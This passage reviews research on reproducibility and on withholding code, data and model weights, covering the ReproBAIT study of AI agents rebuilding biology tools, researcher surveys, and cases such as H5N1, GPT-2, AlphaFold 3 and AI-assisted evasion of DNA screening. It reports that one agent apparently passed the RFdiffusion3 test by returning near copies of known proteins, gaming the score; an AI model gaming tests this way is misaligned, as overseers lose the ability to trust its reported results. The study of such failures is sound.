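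*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) also found higher rates in economics and political science, and in journals that require authors to share data. The requirement may have made authors more careful, or these journals may have attracted authors who were already more careful. Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* calls for further research on whether sharing itself causes the higher rates.

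Success rates follow the same order in SCORE and the AI study, and are highest when authors share both code and data. The figures for reconstructed data suggest that data are harder to do without than code. A researcher can write new code from a good description of the analysis, but can't recreate the answers that 2,000 people gave to a survey in 2011.

### Claims about language models

Checking a claim about a language model may require the model's weights as well as the experiment's code and data. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) set out which kinds of claim require the weights. They compare open-weight models with closed models, which outsiders can use only by sending text and receiving text back.

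| What researchers want to establish | With a closed model | With open weights |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do something at least once | Possible | Possible |
| A proposed answer is right, where people can verify it separately | Possible | Possible |
| How well a model performs | Only if its version stays fixed | Possible |
| Which of two models performs better | Also requires separating each model from the software around it | Possible |
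| Why a model behaves as it does, judging by its outputs | Also requires information that closed systems withhold | Possible |
| Why a model behaves as it does, judging by its internal workings | Not possible | Sometimes, but may also require the training data or code |

Checkers need a fixed version because companies keep changing their models, sometimes without announcing it. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to judge whether numbers were prime, the scores of their March and June 2023 versions differed by as much as 60%. A checker who gets a different answer from the original researchers may be testing a different model. Companies also retire models. When OpenAI announced in March 2023 that it would discontinue Codex, its model for writing code, nearly a hundred papers had relied on it, according to the European Open Source AI Index.

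A second difficulty is that a closed model is usually only one part of a product. The company may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator. If one product does better at arithmetic than another, it may have a better model or just a calculator. The company can also hide the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers. Someone testing a model for medical diagnosis would want to estimate its confidence, and most methods for this use those probabilities. Prompting the model to state its confidence doesn't solve the problem, because the stated confidence may not match the probabilities.

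A company could remove some of these difficulties without releasing the weights by letting researchers choose an exact version, keeping that version available for years and giving them some way to verify that it hasn't changed. That would be enough to test how well the product performs. If the company also let researchers run the model without the surrounding software, they could compare it fairly with others. Researchers could therefore do both in principle without the weights, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that provided the necessary versions and assurances.

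Open weights give researchers a fixed version of the model to study on its own, but some claims cannot be checked with the weights alone. Suppose a company claims that its model has learned to reason about chemistry and cites a high exam score as evidence. Anyone with the weights can confirm the score, but they would need the training data to find out whether it included the exam questions. They would also need the data or the training code to learn which feature of the model's design produced the ability. The product most people use may also behave differently from the open-weight model, and testing the weights does not test the company's filters.

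Small differences in hardware or numerical precision can also change the results, so researchers need to report both even when the weights are public. They should keep their own copy of the weights too, since the company may take down the original. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, advise social scientists to start with small, open models, partly because being able to repeat a finding matters more than a high score on general tests. Small models are also more practical, since a university may be unable to run a very large one even with free access to its weights.

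Critics can sometimes find a serious error with much less. Stoltz and colleagues describe a reexamination of seven papers that each claimed reinforcement learning, a form of training, improved a model's reasoning. The improvements disappeared because the papers' scores for the models before this training were well below those already published elsewhere. A reader could notice this by comparing published figures. In a similar case, a Google DeepMind team claimed to have found 2.2 million new materials, but other researchers reviewed them and found "scant evidence" of anything new or useful.

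### Rebuilding biological tools from a description

A checker needs to know whether a particular claim is true, but someone who wants to use a withheld tool only needs another that works. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily AI agents could supply a working substitute. The researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks.

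The researchers chose three tools. The simplest was a commercial program for designing drug-like molecules, which they do not name. Its makers had published a paper about it but no code or weights. The second was ProteinMPNN, which proposes an amino acid sequence that would fold into a given three-dimensional backbone shape. The most complex was RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures. The researchers tested only some of each tool's functions. For example, they tested molecule generation without the commercial program's later optimisation steps, and protein backbone generation without RFdiffusion3's ability to design around other molecules.

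Four agents attempted each task. Two used closed models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and two used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T. In half of the attempts, the agent received the abstract of the tool's paper, and in the other half, the full paper with its supplementary material. In every attempt, it also had training data and 12 hours on one GPU, but could not search the internet. Each agent made three attempts under each condition, for 72 attempts in all.

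The researchers then ran each new tool on test cases the agent had never seen. They expressed its score as a percentage of the original tool's score on the same measure. A result of 100% means the new tool matched the original on that measure, though the two may still differ in other respects.

| Agent | Commercial molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.6 / 100.7 | 101.0 / 109.5 | 19.6 / 22.8 |
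| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.8 / 99.5 | 82.1 / 90.5 | 101.1 / 99.6 (copied known structures) |
| Kimi K3 | 100.7 / 99.2 | 87.1 / 92.0 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100.5 / 99.9 | 67.9 / 76.7 | 2.1 / 18.2 |
| Average cost per attempt | $12.73 | $19.22 | $31.24 |

The table gives average scores in per cent, with the abstract-only result before the full-paper result. All four agents matched the commercial tool, the only one whose code had never been public. However, the measure was the share of generated molecules that are chemically valid, which was an easy test, and the original tool had already scored 97.5%. The agents' molecules were also varied and mostly absent from the training data, so the agents had not scored well by repeating one valid molecule. Nobody tested whether any of the molecules would make a useful drug.

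The ProteinMPNN test measured how often the new tool chose the same amino acid as the natural protein. The original does so about half the time. Claude Opus 5's tool did slightly better when the agent had only the abstract, and about 10% better when it had the full paper. The researchers do not conclude that the agent built a better tool overall, because it was working specifically to raise this score. Earlier laboratory tests found that 76% to 88% of the original tool's designs folded correctly, but designs from the agents' tools were not tested this way.

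The costs cover the agents' use of language models and GPUs, but not the researchers' earlier work collecting the training data, writing the instructions and building the scoring system. Counted this way, a few attempts at ProteinMPNN cost less than a day of a biologist's time. Muthupandiyan and colleagues contrast this with OpenFold, a project in which dozens of academics retrained the protein-structure model AlphaFold2 from scratch.

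### The failure on the most complex tool

No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match it, but its program looked up known proteins and returned near copies. Between 86% and 98% of its structures were almost identical to entries in the public Protein Data Bank. The researchers found the problem by examining the structures, because the scores alone looked like a success. Critics cannot make this kind of check when a laboratory publishes a benchmark score but keeps the outputs private.

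Claude Opus 5 reached about 60% of the original's score in its best attempts. But its proteins consisted almost entirely of helices and lacked the flat sheets that natural proteins usually contain. The researchers suspect that such helical proteins score well because they are easier to fold. Kimi K3 scored zero in all six attempts.

These failures may reflect the time limit more than the agents' abilities. The researchers also ran the original RFdiffusion3 training code for 12 hours on the same GPU, and it scored zero too. Its developers had trained the released version for far longer. This suggests that computing power can be an obstacle even for someone who has the code. The agents might have succeeded with more computing power, so the result doesn't show that complex tools are safe from rebuilding. The researchers did not test AlphaFold 3, which they rated as even more complex.

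In the same comparison for ProteinMPNN, the original training code reached 89% of the published performance in 12 hours, less than Claude Opus 5 achieved from the abstract. The agent could adapt its design to the time available, while the researchers ran the original code unchanged. A person with the code could have adapted it too. Still, the result suggests that the best agent was limited mainly by something other than not having the code.

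### What the abstract gave away

The full paper improved the average ProteinMPNN score from 84.5% to 92.2%. It made no useful difference for the commercial tool, which had almost no room to improve. The RFdiffusion3 scores varied too much to show whether the paper helped. At first sight, a laboratory seems to gain little protection by publishing only the abstract.

But the agents may have known more than the abstract told them. ProteinMPNN came out in 2022, and its paper and code are public, so the language models may have learned from them during training. The abstract-only instructions also named the tool and cited its paper. The researchers had another language model look for signs that the agents were recalling details they hadn't been given, and it flagged 17 of the 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN. When they compared the agents' programs with the original code, they found only modest copying,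 with the highest average at 6.3% of the text, for Claude Opus 5 with the abstract alone.

Memory is less likely to explain the results for the commercial tool, because its code was never public and only three of the 24 attempts showed possible signs of recall. This tool is therefore the closest case to a new tool whose makers withhold the code. But it was also the simplest tool and had the easiest measure, so it is the weakest test of rebuilding. A stronger test would use a complex tool that its makers had not yet described in public, and compare agents given the abstract, the paper, or only the goal.

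*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect published methods to matter. It tested agents on three practical molecular biology tasks, and all the agents did better than the median human expert. They were strongest on the two tasks with well-documented published methods and weakest on the one without. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the missing method may not explain the whole gap. But the result is consistent with withholding a new method making work harder for an agent, even if withholding code for a familiar one doesn't.

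ReproBAIT also shows how much an agent's score can depend on the software around its language model. In a smaller, three-hour experiment with the ProteinMPNN paper, Kimi K3 scored 71.9% with one control program and zero with another, probably because it had trouble operating the second program's tools. Such a change barely affected Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A single failed attempt might therefore falsely reassure a developer that outsiders could not rebuild a tool.

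### Who loses when code is withheld

The two kinds of test suggest that withholding code may hinder people who want to check a paper more than people who want to misuse the tool it describes. Without code, Gundersen and colleagues reproduced only a third of the papers, but the best agents still built working substitutes for two of the three tools. If a paper and suitable data are enough to rebuild a tool, withholding its code does little to prevent misuse.

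The difference comes from what misusers and checkers need. Suppose a paper attributes a tool's accuracy to a new way of representing proteins. A misuser can have an agent build the tool in any way that works, make several attempts and keep the best. A checker has to find out whether the new representation produced the accuracy. Building an equally accurate tool with a different design wouldn't settle that, and neither would a failed attempt, since the checker may have misunderstood the method.

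Agents also weaken Shevlane and Dafoe's point that less capable users gain most from released code. Someone with little training in machine learning may now be able to have an agent write substitute code from the paper for about $20. In the test for withholding one component, this raises the probability that attackers can rebuild the withheld component.

This argument may not hold for every tool. The two studies tested different things, since Gundersen and colleagues worked by hand on older papers, while the agents in ReproBAIT had a clear target and ready-made data. An honest checker could also have an agent reconstruct the missing code and then inspect the result, which might reduce the loss from withholding, although the checker still could not be sure that the reconstruction matched the original. Finally, the agents could not rebuild the most complex tool within the 12 hours, so its developers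 may still gain some time by withholding both code and weights.

The makers of agents can also refuse to help. The researchers wanted to test Claude Fable 5, but it refused the tasks. Such refusals offer limited protection, because Kimi K3 averaged 92% on ProteinMPNN with the full paper, and its open weights let people run it on their own computers without a company approving each request.

Withholding code makes more sense when a tool is too expensive to rebuild, or when the code contains an essential method that the paper leaves out. In the second case, checkers also lose access to part of the method. Vetted access to the code would let them look for errors without a public release. Others could still rebuild the tool, but developers would not be hindering checkers for little gain in safety.

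### Shifting control to data

If agents can supply the missing code, developers who fear misuse may turn to the training data. Muthupandiyan and colleagues recommend more research on this approach. Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five "Biosecurity Data Levels" for data about pathogens. Each type of data is assigned a level based on how much they expect it to contribute to dangerous abilities in AI models trained on it. They also outline rules for newly created dual-use data.

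They reason that an AI model's abilities depend closely on its training data, while computing power and programming help are now widely available. More than 100 researchers at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI, such as developing biological weapons. Unlike closing a whole field, sorting data by risk would let most biologists go on sharing their data as before.

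ReproBAIT gives this proposal only indirect support. Every agent received training data, so the experiment doesn't show how the agents would have done without it. The data for ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion3 came from public collections of protein structures, which nobody could now withdraw from everyone who has a copy. The researchers didn't have the commercial tool's original selection of molecules, so they supplied about a million drug-like molecules instead. The agents still matched the tool on its main measure, which suggests that controlling one data set achieves little if another can replace it.

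Data controls should therefore work best for information that is new, expensive to produce and hard to replace. This is consistent with Bloomfield and colleagues' attention to newly created data. A laboratory result that took years of experiments may be much harder to reconstruct than a computer program, even for a very capable agent. But an adversary with a good laboratory could repeat some experiments, so the time gained by withholding data would vary between data sets.

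A developer can also exclude hazardous data from a model's training and then release the weights. This would be a good compromise if it removed a dangerous ability and left the useful ones intact, because outsiders could still run and study the model. To test whether it does, researchers would need to train two models, one with the hazardous data and one without it but otherwise identical, and compare both their dangerous and their ordinary abilities. ReproBAIT did not make this comparison, and Bloomfield and colleagues' tiers are based on expectations about what each type of data contributes.

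Those expectations may be hard to get right. Michaelov and colleagues point out that adding training data, even from similar sources, can change a model's performance abruptly and unpredictably. The limits created by excluding data also aren't permanent, since people who have the weights may be able to restore a missing ability through further training. These limits are therefore more likely to last if access to the hazardous data also stays restricted.

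Restricting data makes research harder to check, possibly more so than restricting code. In SCORE, precise reproduction was rare when researchers had to reconstruct the data. In the AI study, problems with the data were the clearest sign that a reproduction would fail. If a group trains a model on restricted pathogen data and claims that it predicts which mutations make a virus more dangerous, outsiders can't properly check the claim from the paper and code alone.

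This drawback would affect a fairly small part of research if the upper tiers stayed narrow. Vetted critics could work with the restricted data on a secure computer and publish their conclusions without the data. They would need to see how the original team selected and divided its records, because Gundersen and colleagues' attempts failed most often for lack of those details.

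## Surveys of what researchers think must be shared

Reproduction tests show which components someone needs to check a result, but what researchers release also depends on what they think they owe one another. Surveys can record these opinions, which can be compared with what researchers do when a stranger asks for their data.

### Machine-learning researchers in 2019

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences. They emailed 3,030 people in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Each respondent saw three of seven components, chosen at random, and rated how openly researchers should share them with the public:

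- 5: researchers must share it every time
- 4: they need a very strong reason not to share it
- 3: they are encouraged to share it
- 2: sharing is preferred but not paramount
- 1: the choice is entirely theirs
- 0: it doesn't matter

The top two levels roughly correspond to an absolute rule and a strong default. The table gives average scores for all respondents and by where they took their first degree.

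| Component | Everyone | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 | 4.78 | 4.86 | 4.81 |
| Results | 4.63 | 4.59 | 4.85 | 4.58 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 | 4.45 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 | 4.25 | 4.38 | 4.39 |
| Code | 3.74 | 3.92 | 3.94 | 3.40 |
| Training data | 3.54 | 3.61 | 3.67 | 3.45 |
| Trained model | 3.46 | 4.04 | 3.29 | 3.16 |

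Respondents thought researchers should almost always share their results and describe their methods. For a high-level description of methods, 84% chose "every time", but only 22% chose it for the trained model. It is uncertain whether training data or trained models ranked higher overall, because the difference between their scores is well within the margin of error.

Trained models scored low overall, but respondents with first degrees from Asia rated them slightly above code, and almost a full point higher than respondents with North American degrees did. Each regional score comes from only 33 to 57 people, but a gap that large would rarely arise by chance, even allowing for the number of comparisons in the table. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academic and industry researchers.

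A low score for weights doesn't show that respondents feared misuse. The question didn't mention danger or ask for reasons, so some respondents may have scored weights low because they thought models were expensive to host, commercially valuable or easy to retrain from the code. It also covered only public sharing, so respondents who wanted vetted critics to have the model couldn't say so.

### Support for review before publication

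In a separate question about harm, Zhang and colleagues asked whether research institutions should practise pre-publication review, which they defined as a discussion of the ethics of publishing work that has some chance of adverse impact. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour and be able to change what the team published. Fifty-nine per cent of respondents agreed that institutions should do this, 20% of them strongly, and about a third disagreed.

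The measure that respondents supported is fairly mild. Nobody from outside the research team had to attend, so a respondent could agree without wanting to give anyone else a veto. The question also described the review as "informed", "substantive" and "serious", which may have made it hard to oppose. Far fewer respondents might have supported a committee that could block papers.

Respondents who knew more about AI safety research, or thought it deserved higher priority, were more likely to support review, but they did not differ significantly from the others in how openly they thought researchers should share their work. This fits Whittlestone and Ovadya's view that a person can favour caution without caring less about openness. But the evidence is weak because Zhang and colleagues averaged each person's scores over whichever three components that person had seen. The average could have hidden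 a preference among safety-minded respondents for withholding only the weights.

Outsiders can't check this, because Zhang and colleagues did not release individual answers. They had promised respondents privacy, and people in such a small community might have been identifiable, so they published detailed averages instead. Copyright kept Coakley and colleagues from sharing the papers they analysed, so they posted code that downloads them. A checker can use that code to recover the papers, which is impossible with confidential answers.

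People who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. Zhang and colleagues looked up 446 researchers who had not responded and found that 68% worked in academia, compared with 80% of respondents. This difference probably has little effect on the ranking. Academics gave trained models an average score of 3.54 and industry researchers 3.05, so correcting the balance would lower the overall score by only about 0.06. A bias towards people interested in AI governance would be harder to detect, since that interest can't be inferred from job titles and citation counts.

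The answers also date from a time when OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages and no model that respondents had in mind could have rebuilt a biological tool from an abstract. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) is a more recent survey of the field, but it covers critique, not code or weights, so it doesn't show whether researchers still rank weights last. Its respondents did see practical benefits in openness. About 40% thought open reviewing would deter reviewers from submitting reviews written wholly by AI, while 10% thought it would encourage them. About 70% thought that publishing rejected manuscripts with their authors' names could deter careless AI-written submissions.

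### What scientists say about Merton's norms

Melissa Anderson, Brian Martinson and Raymond De Vries surveyed 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health about Merton's norms, which include common ownership and organised scepticism. They asked respondents whether they agreed with the norms, whether they followed them, and whether other scientists did, according to *How closely do we conform to Merton's norms?* by BITSS, a group that promotes transparency in the social sciences.

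Most scientists subscribe to the norms as ideals, but respondents in *Normative dissonance in science* (2007) thought that, on average, other scientists acted against the norms more than they followed them. Respondents saw a larger gap between ideals and behaviour in other scientists than in themselves. Fields that respondents described as competitive showed more behaviour contrary to the norms.

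These answers are not a reliable measure of how secretive science is. People tend to flatter themselves, and *Bounded research ethicality* found that researchers rated themselves as better than others in their field at following good research practice. Researchers may also judge their colleagues by a few notorious cases. The true level of secrecy could therefore lie between what scientists say about themselves and what they say about others.

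Researchers' low opinion of their colleagues may still affect what they share. If sharing rests on a contract, as Strevens argues, a scientist who believes that most of her rivals hide their work has less reason to keep her side of it, even if she is wrong about them.

More recent surveys found weaker support for the norms themselves. *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* found that only small majorities of researchers supported common ownership and organised scepticism. Support for disinterestedness was less clear, and a small majority said that researchers should change their interests to get funding. The survey measured commitment through specific practices, and people often endorse a principle more readily than a practice that would disadvantage them, so support may not have declined since 2007.

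*Why researchers cut corners* asked how often researchers should behave in 20 different ways, then used factor analysis to group questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. Questions about common ownership and questions about organised scepticism formed separate groups, so the two norms seem to be partly distinct in scientists' minds as well as in theory.

Respondents may also understand the same words differently. For *Embracing Transparency*, Chakravorti, Gautam and Rajtmajer (2025) interviewed 18 early-career researchers in the United States who study how people use computers. Four of them thought of open science mainly as free access to papers, and several believed it did not apply to qualitative research, such as studies based on interviews. If a survey asked these researchers whether they supported open science, a "yes" might not show whether they supported sharing data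 or code. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by naming each component.

### Geneticists who asked for data

Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed 1,240 geneticists and 600 other scientists about their experience with requests for information, data or materials related to published findings. The Harvard Gazette (2002) reported that 47% of the geneticists who had made such requests had been refused at least once in the previous three years. Only 12% of geneticists said they had refused someone else.

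Yet scientists granted about 90% of requests, according to HealthDay's *Selfish Science* (2002). This is compatible with half of geneticists having been refused data, because one person can make many requests. If each request has a 10% chance of refusal, someone who makes six has a 47% chance of at least one refusal.

A few scientists with popular materials may receive many of the requests and make most of the refusals, which could also explain the difference between 47% and 12%. But some people probably forgot their own refusals or preferred not to report them. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* found a similar difference in a 2003 survey of 1,077 life science trainees. Twenty-three per cent said another scientist had refused them something related to published research, and 7.9% said they had refused such a request. The 23% is a share of all trainees, including those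 who never asked, so it doesn't show that trainees were refused less often than the geneticists.

Geneticists said they refused to share because they lacked time or money, or wanted to protect their own or their colleagues' future publications. None of these reasons concerns misuse, and they support Heesen's suggestion that scientists share less of the material that journals don't reward them for publishing. HealthDay reports that the refusals sometimes left scientists unable to confirm published work.

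### Data "available on request"

Many papers state that the authors will provide their data on request. Researchers can test this promise by writing to ask for the data, a method that doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty about past behaviour.

*Data sharing statements* describes a test of this kind in clinical research. The researchers emailed 419 authors who had said that their data were available on request, and 137 replied. Of those contacted, 43 (about 10%) were able or willing to share the data needed to repeat the main analysis. Another 49 agreed with conditions, and 26 refused. *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* describes a smaller test, in which the researchers wrote to 38 authors whose articles had indicated that data were available, and six sent them.

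*Data sharing practices and data availability upon request differ across scientific disciplines* reports that researchers who asked authors for their data obtained it in 39% of cases, with a range of 28% to 56% across fields. The rate was 56% for newer papers and 29% for older ones, so a promise to share data on request may become less reliable as a paper ages.

*Expanding the data Ark* sought data from highly cited social science papers, but 117 data sets remained unavailable. For 93 of them, the authors never replied. Authors explicitly refused in 21 cases, most often citing legal or ethical limits or saying that the data did not belong to them. Only one wanted to keep exclusive use of the data. In an earlier survey, geneticists were more willing to say that they were protecting future publications. Perhaps authors give a more respectable reason to a stranger who wants their data, although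 the fields and periods also differ.

Some requests go unanswered because authors have changed jobs or abandoned their email addresses, but personal connections seem to matter too. *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* reports that 52% of requests to brain-imaging researchers received a reply and 29% produced relevant data. Authors were less likely to answer people they did not know. This makes sharing on request poorly suited to critique, because the most independent critics are often strangers. It is a form of managed access, but the authors control it and usually nobody makes them answer. An independent archive with published rules would come closer to Longino's condition that no relevant critic be shut out.

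### Stated priorities and practice

Scientists' general support for sharing is a poor guide to what a particular field shares. By 2024 most papers at leading AI conferences came with open code, but *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) found that only 12.2% of 3,967 articles on prediction models shared their code. Among the 71 journals with more than ten articles, 17 had none with shared code, while *Nature Communications* had a rate of 71%, based on only 14 articles. Of the articles that cited TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline, 29% shared code, compared with 11% of those that cited TRIPOD. The customs of a journal or research group may influence authors more than their private views do, although authors who already share code may also choose particular journals and guidelines.

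The ranking by machine-learning researchers also differs from what people need to check results. Respondents felt most strongly about sharing high-level descriptions of methods, but Gundersen and colleagues had a description for every paper they tried to reproduce and still failed with most of those that lacked code. They recommend that authors share code and data by default and justify any exception, and they suggest that conferences might reject papers whose authors give poor reasons. This recommendation corresponds to level 4 on the survey's scale, slightly above the average scores for code and training data.

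The respondents could still be right, because they rated what researchers are obliged to share, and that depends on how much work sharing takes as well as how useful it is. Writing a paragraph about a method is easy, while preparing a data set for strangers may take weeks. But the ranking is limited as evidence of what research needs. A survey of surgeons in 1850 would have accurately recorded little support for washing hands before an operation, even though not washing them was harmful. Surveys are more useful for predicting whether researchers will accept a policy. A rule requiring the release of every trained model would have met a lot of resistance in 2019, whatever its merits.

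A survey could reveal more about why researchers disagree by randomly varying the facts of a case. For example, half the respondents might read that a model could help criminals and half that it could not, and both groups would then rate the release of its paper, code and weights. If Whittlestone and Ovadya are right that the dispute is mostly about consequences, the two groups should give quite different answers. Asking separately about public release and access for vetted critics would also show whether people who want to withhold the weights oppose all sharing or only public release.

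## Cases of partial release for fear of misuse

A survey respondent can favour caution without giving anything up, but researchers who hold back part of their own work have to decide what to withhold, from whom and for how long, and other researchers may object. The best-known cases since 2011 involve a virus, a language model and a program that predicts the shapes of molecules. A less well-known case involves software that screens DNA orders.

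### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found genetic changes that let H5N1, a bird influenza, spread between ferrets. Ferrets catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it.

The US National Institutes of Health had funded both studies, and its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) considered whether journals should publish them. The board's 22 voting members and about two dozen others debated this for five and a half weeks, in hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. In November the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the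 full methods and data. Only selected scientists would receive these, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*.

The board feared both terrorism and an accidental release of the virus, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. *The NSABB Recommendations*, a commentary on the decision, describes the cuts as a way to prevent others from replicating the work. Checking the results by replication conflicted with safety, because a scientist who successfully repeats the experiment has made the virus. A critic could examine the reasoning and original data without repeating the experiment, but the public versions would have left out much of that material too.

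The advice was not binding, but *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back. The plan to share the details selectively never took effect because the United States had no working system for giving sensitive results to vetted scientists around the world.

In March 2012, the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to communicate Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to communicate the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. NIH attributed the change to clearer manuscripts, advice from influenza experts, unpublished epidemiological data and security information. The government agreed on 20 April, The Scientist reported. Both papers had been published by the end of June, about seven months after the board's first advice.

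Outsiders couldn't properly check the work during those months, but the confidential review improved it. Fouchier's revision made clear that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died, a point many people had misunderstood. The restriction on the details lasted until the board withdrew it, but it could not have contained the attention hazard, because Fouchier had already described his findings at a conference and the board had always meant to publish the conclusions.

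The reversal is also some evidence for Whittlestone and Ovadya's suggestion that people who disagree about a release mostly disagree about its effects. In its March statement, NSABB (2012) strongly supported unrestricted communication of research as a general principle. The board had recommended redaction four months earlier and changed its advice after learning more about the benefits and risks. However, the manuscripts had also changed, and six members still opposed releasing the details of Fouchier's.

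### GPT-2

When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it released a small version, with 117 million parameters, and the code for generating text from it. It withheld the weights of the larger versions, the training code and key parts of the training data. Crootof (2019) writes in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that the company did so because people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abuse and spam.

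In May, OpenAI released a version with 345 million parameters and offered two larger ones to a few partners working on countermeasures. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, nine months after the announcement.

Outsiders could check part of the claim throughout. Anyone could run the smaller versions and see how the writing improved with size, while the partners could test the larger ones. Crootof thought that sharing with partners also reduced the familiar tendency of closed research to favour large institutions over small ones. OpenAI still chose the partners, however.

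The secrecy did not last the full nine months. Connor Leahy, a programmer working independently, rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter model and planned to release it, but decided not to because he wanted to help establish norms of responsible release. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own version in August. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, since Leahy's restraint could not keep such a model from the public once one other team decided to publish.

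OpenAI's decision had more influence on other laboratories. Crootof reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, limited the release of a chatbot and described how people could misuse it. Grover's developers held back their largest model, partly because of OpenAI's argument, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a model about as large as those already public. This imitation would have made OpenAI's delay more useful if GPT-2 had been dangerous, but it added to the delay's drawbacks if the model was harmless.

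When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The model may have been harmless, the delay may have given people time to prepare, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. The public record isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

Some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others suggested it rename itself "ClosedAI". A group can use safety as an excuse for self-interested secrecy, which Crootof called the pretext problem. She proposes that researchers disclose what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can judge the explanation. This was practical for GPT-2 because critics could test the small versions. It would work less well for a system that nobody outside the company could use in any form.

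### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024. The model predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including possible drugs. The paper included a step-by-step outline of the algorithm, but no runnable code or model weights. Scientists could use the model through a free website, but only for non-commercial work. At first they could make only ten predictions a day, and they had to choose small molecules from a fixed list, so they couldn't test new drug candidates.

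More than a thousand scientists signed a protest letter arguing that readers could not properly test or build on the work, and that *Nature* had not applied its own policy on sharing code. Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, said he had asked for the code and never received it. Even if publishing the code was dangerous, the journal could have let reviewers inspect it in confidence.

The stated reasons mixed safety with business. DeepMind said it had consulted more than 50 experts about the model's risks and benefits, including in biosecurity, and the journal also mentioned biosecurity when it defended its decision. But DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli said the company had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery. The commercial motive explains the website's terms better than safety does, because a drug company's chemists are more likely than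 other scientists to compete with Isomorphic but not obviously more likely to build a weapon.

Within days of the protest, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. In November 2024 it published the code and began giving the weights to academics who applied for them. By then the Chinese company Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery had released similar models. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released another that month, Boltz-1, with code and weights that even companies could use freely.

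Skilled teams therefore needed only months to build substitutes for a tool that ReproBAIT rated as more complex than any it gave its AI agents. Withholding the code did little to delay such teams.

The rebuilds also gave outsiders some evidence that the general approach works, but scientists still needed DeepMind's own model to verify the numbers in the original paper.

### The DNA screening paper

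Companies that make DNA to order use software to check for sequences that resemble those of known toxins and viruses. In *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported that AI could help people get around this software. They used openly available tools to redesign 72 potentially dangerous proteins, changing the sequences while trying to preserve the structures. They generated tens of thousands of variants on a computer but made none of the proteins for this study, so they could only predict which would work.

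The screening programs missed many of the variants. The researchers, led by a team at Microsoft, told the programs' makers and other biosecurity experts in confidence, and makers updated their software before the paper came out. Afterwards, the programs caught on average about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. Programmers handle software flaws in much the same way, and the approach suits this problem better than it suited GPT-2 because makers of screening software can issue patches.

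The published paper describes the problem and the results but omits the variants and some of the code. People who want the omitted material apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, which considers who they are and what they plan to do. It sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it would be to release, and an endowment pays for the scheme.

Readers without approval can't rerun the analysis, but the makers of screening software, who had the most urgent reason to check it, worked with the data before publication. The authors also don't decide alone which critics get access later. This avoids many of the problems that arise when scientists offer data "on request" and then ignore strangers, although an outside gatekeeper could be slow or too strict.

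The restriction may be useful only for a limited time, because the design tools are public and a skilled person could use them to generate new variants. That person would still have to find out which variants pass the updated software, and the withheld data would save them much of this work. The arrangement is too recent for anyone to know how well it will work, or how fairly the organisation will treat critics.

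### What famous cases leave out

The H5N1, GPT-2 and AlphaFold 3 cases are well known mostly because researchers argued about them. If an author removes a paragraph after a colleague's warning and nobody complains, the decision leaves almost no public trace. The famous cases therefore overrepresent restrictions that seemed unjustified, affected many researchers or came from prominent organisations, and they probably make withholding look more controversial than it usually is.

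The known cases may also make secrecy look less effective than it is. When someone rebuilds a withheld model and publishes it, people learn that secrecy failed, but they may never hear about a method that stayed secret. But a result that stays secret may contain an error that nobody finds, so the unknown cases don't all favour caution.

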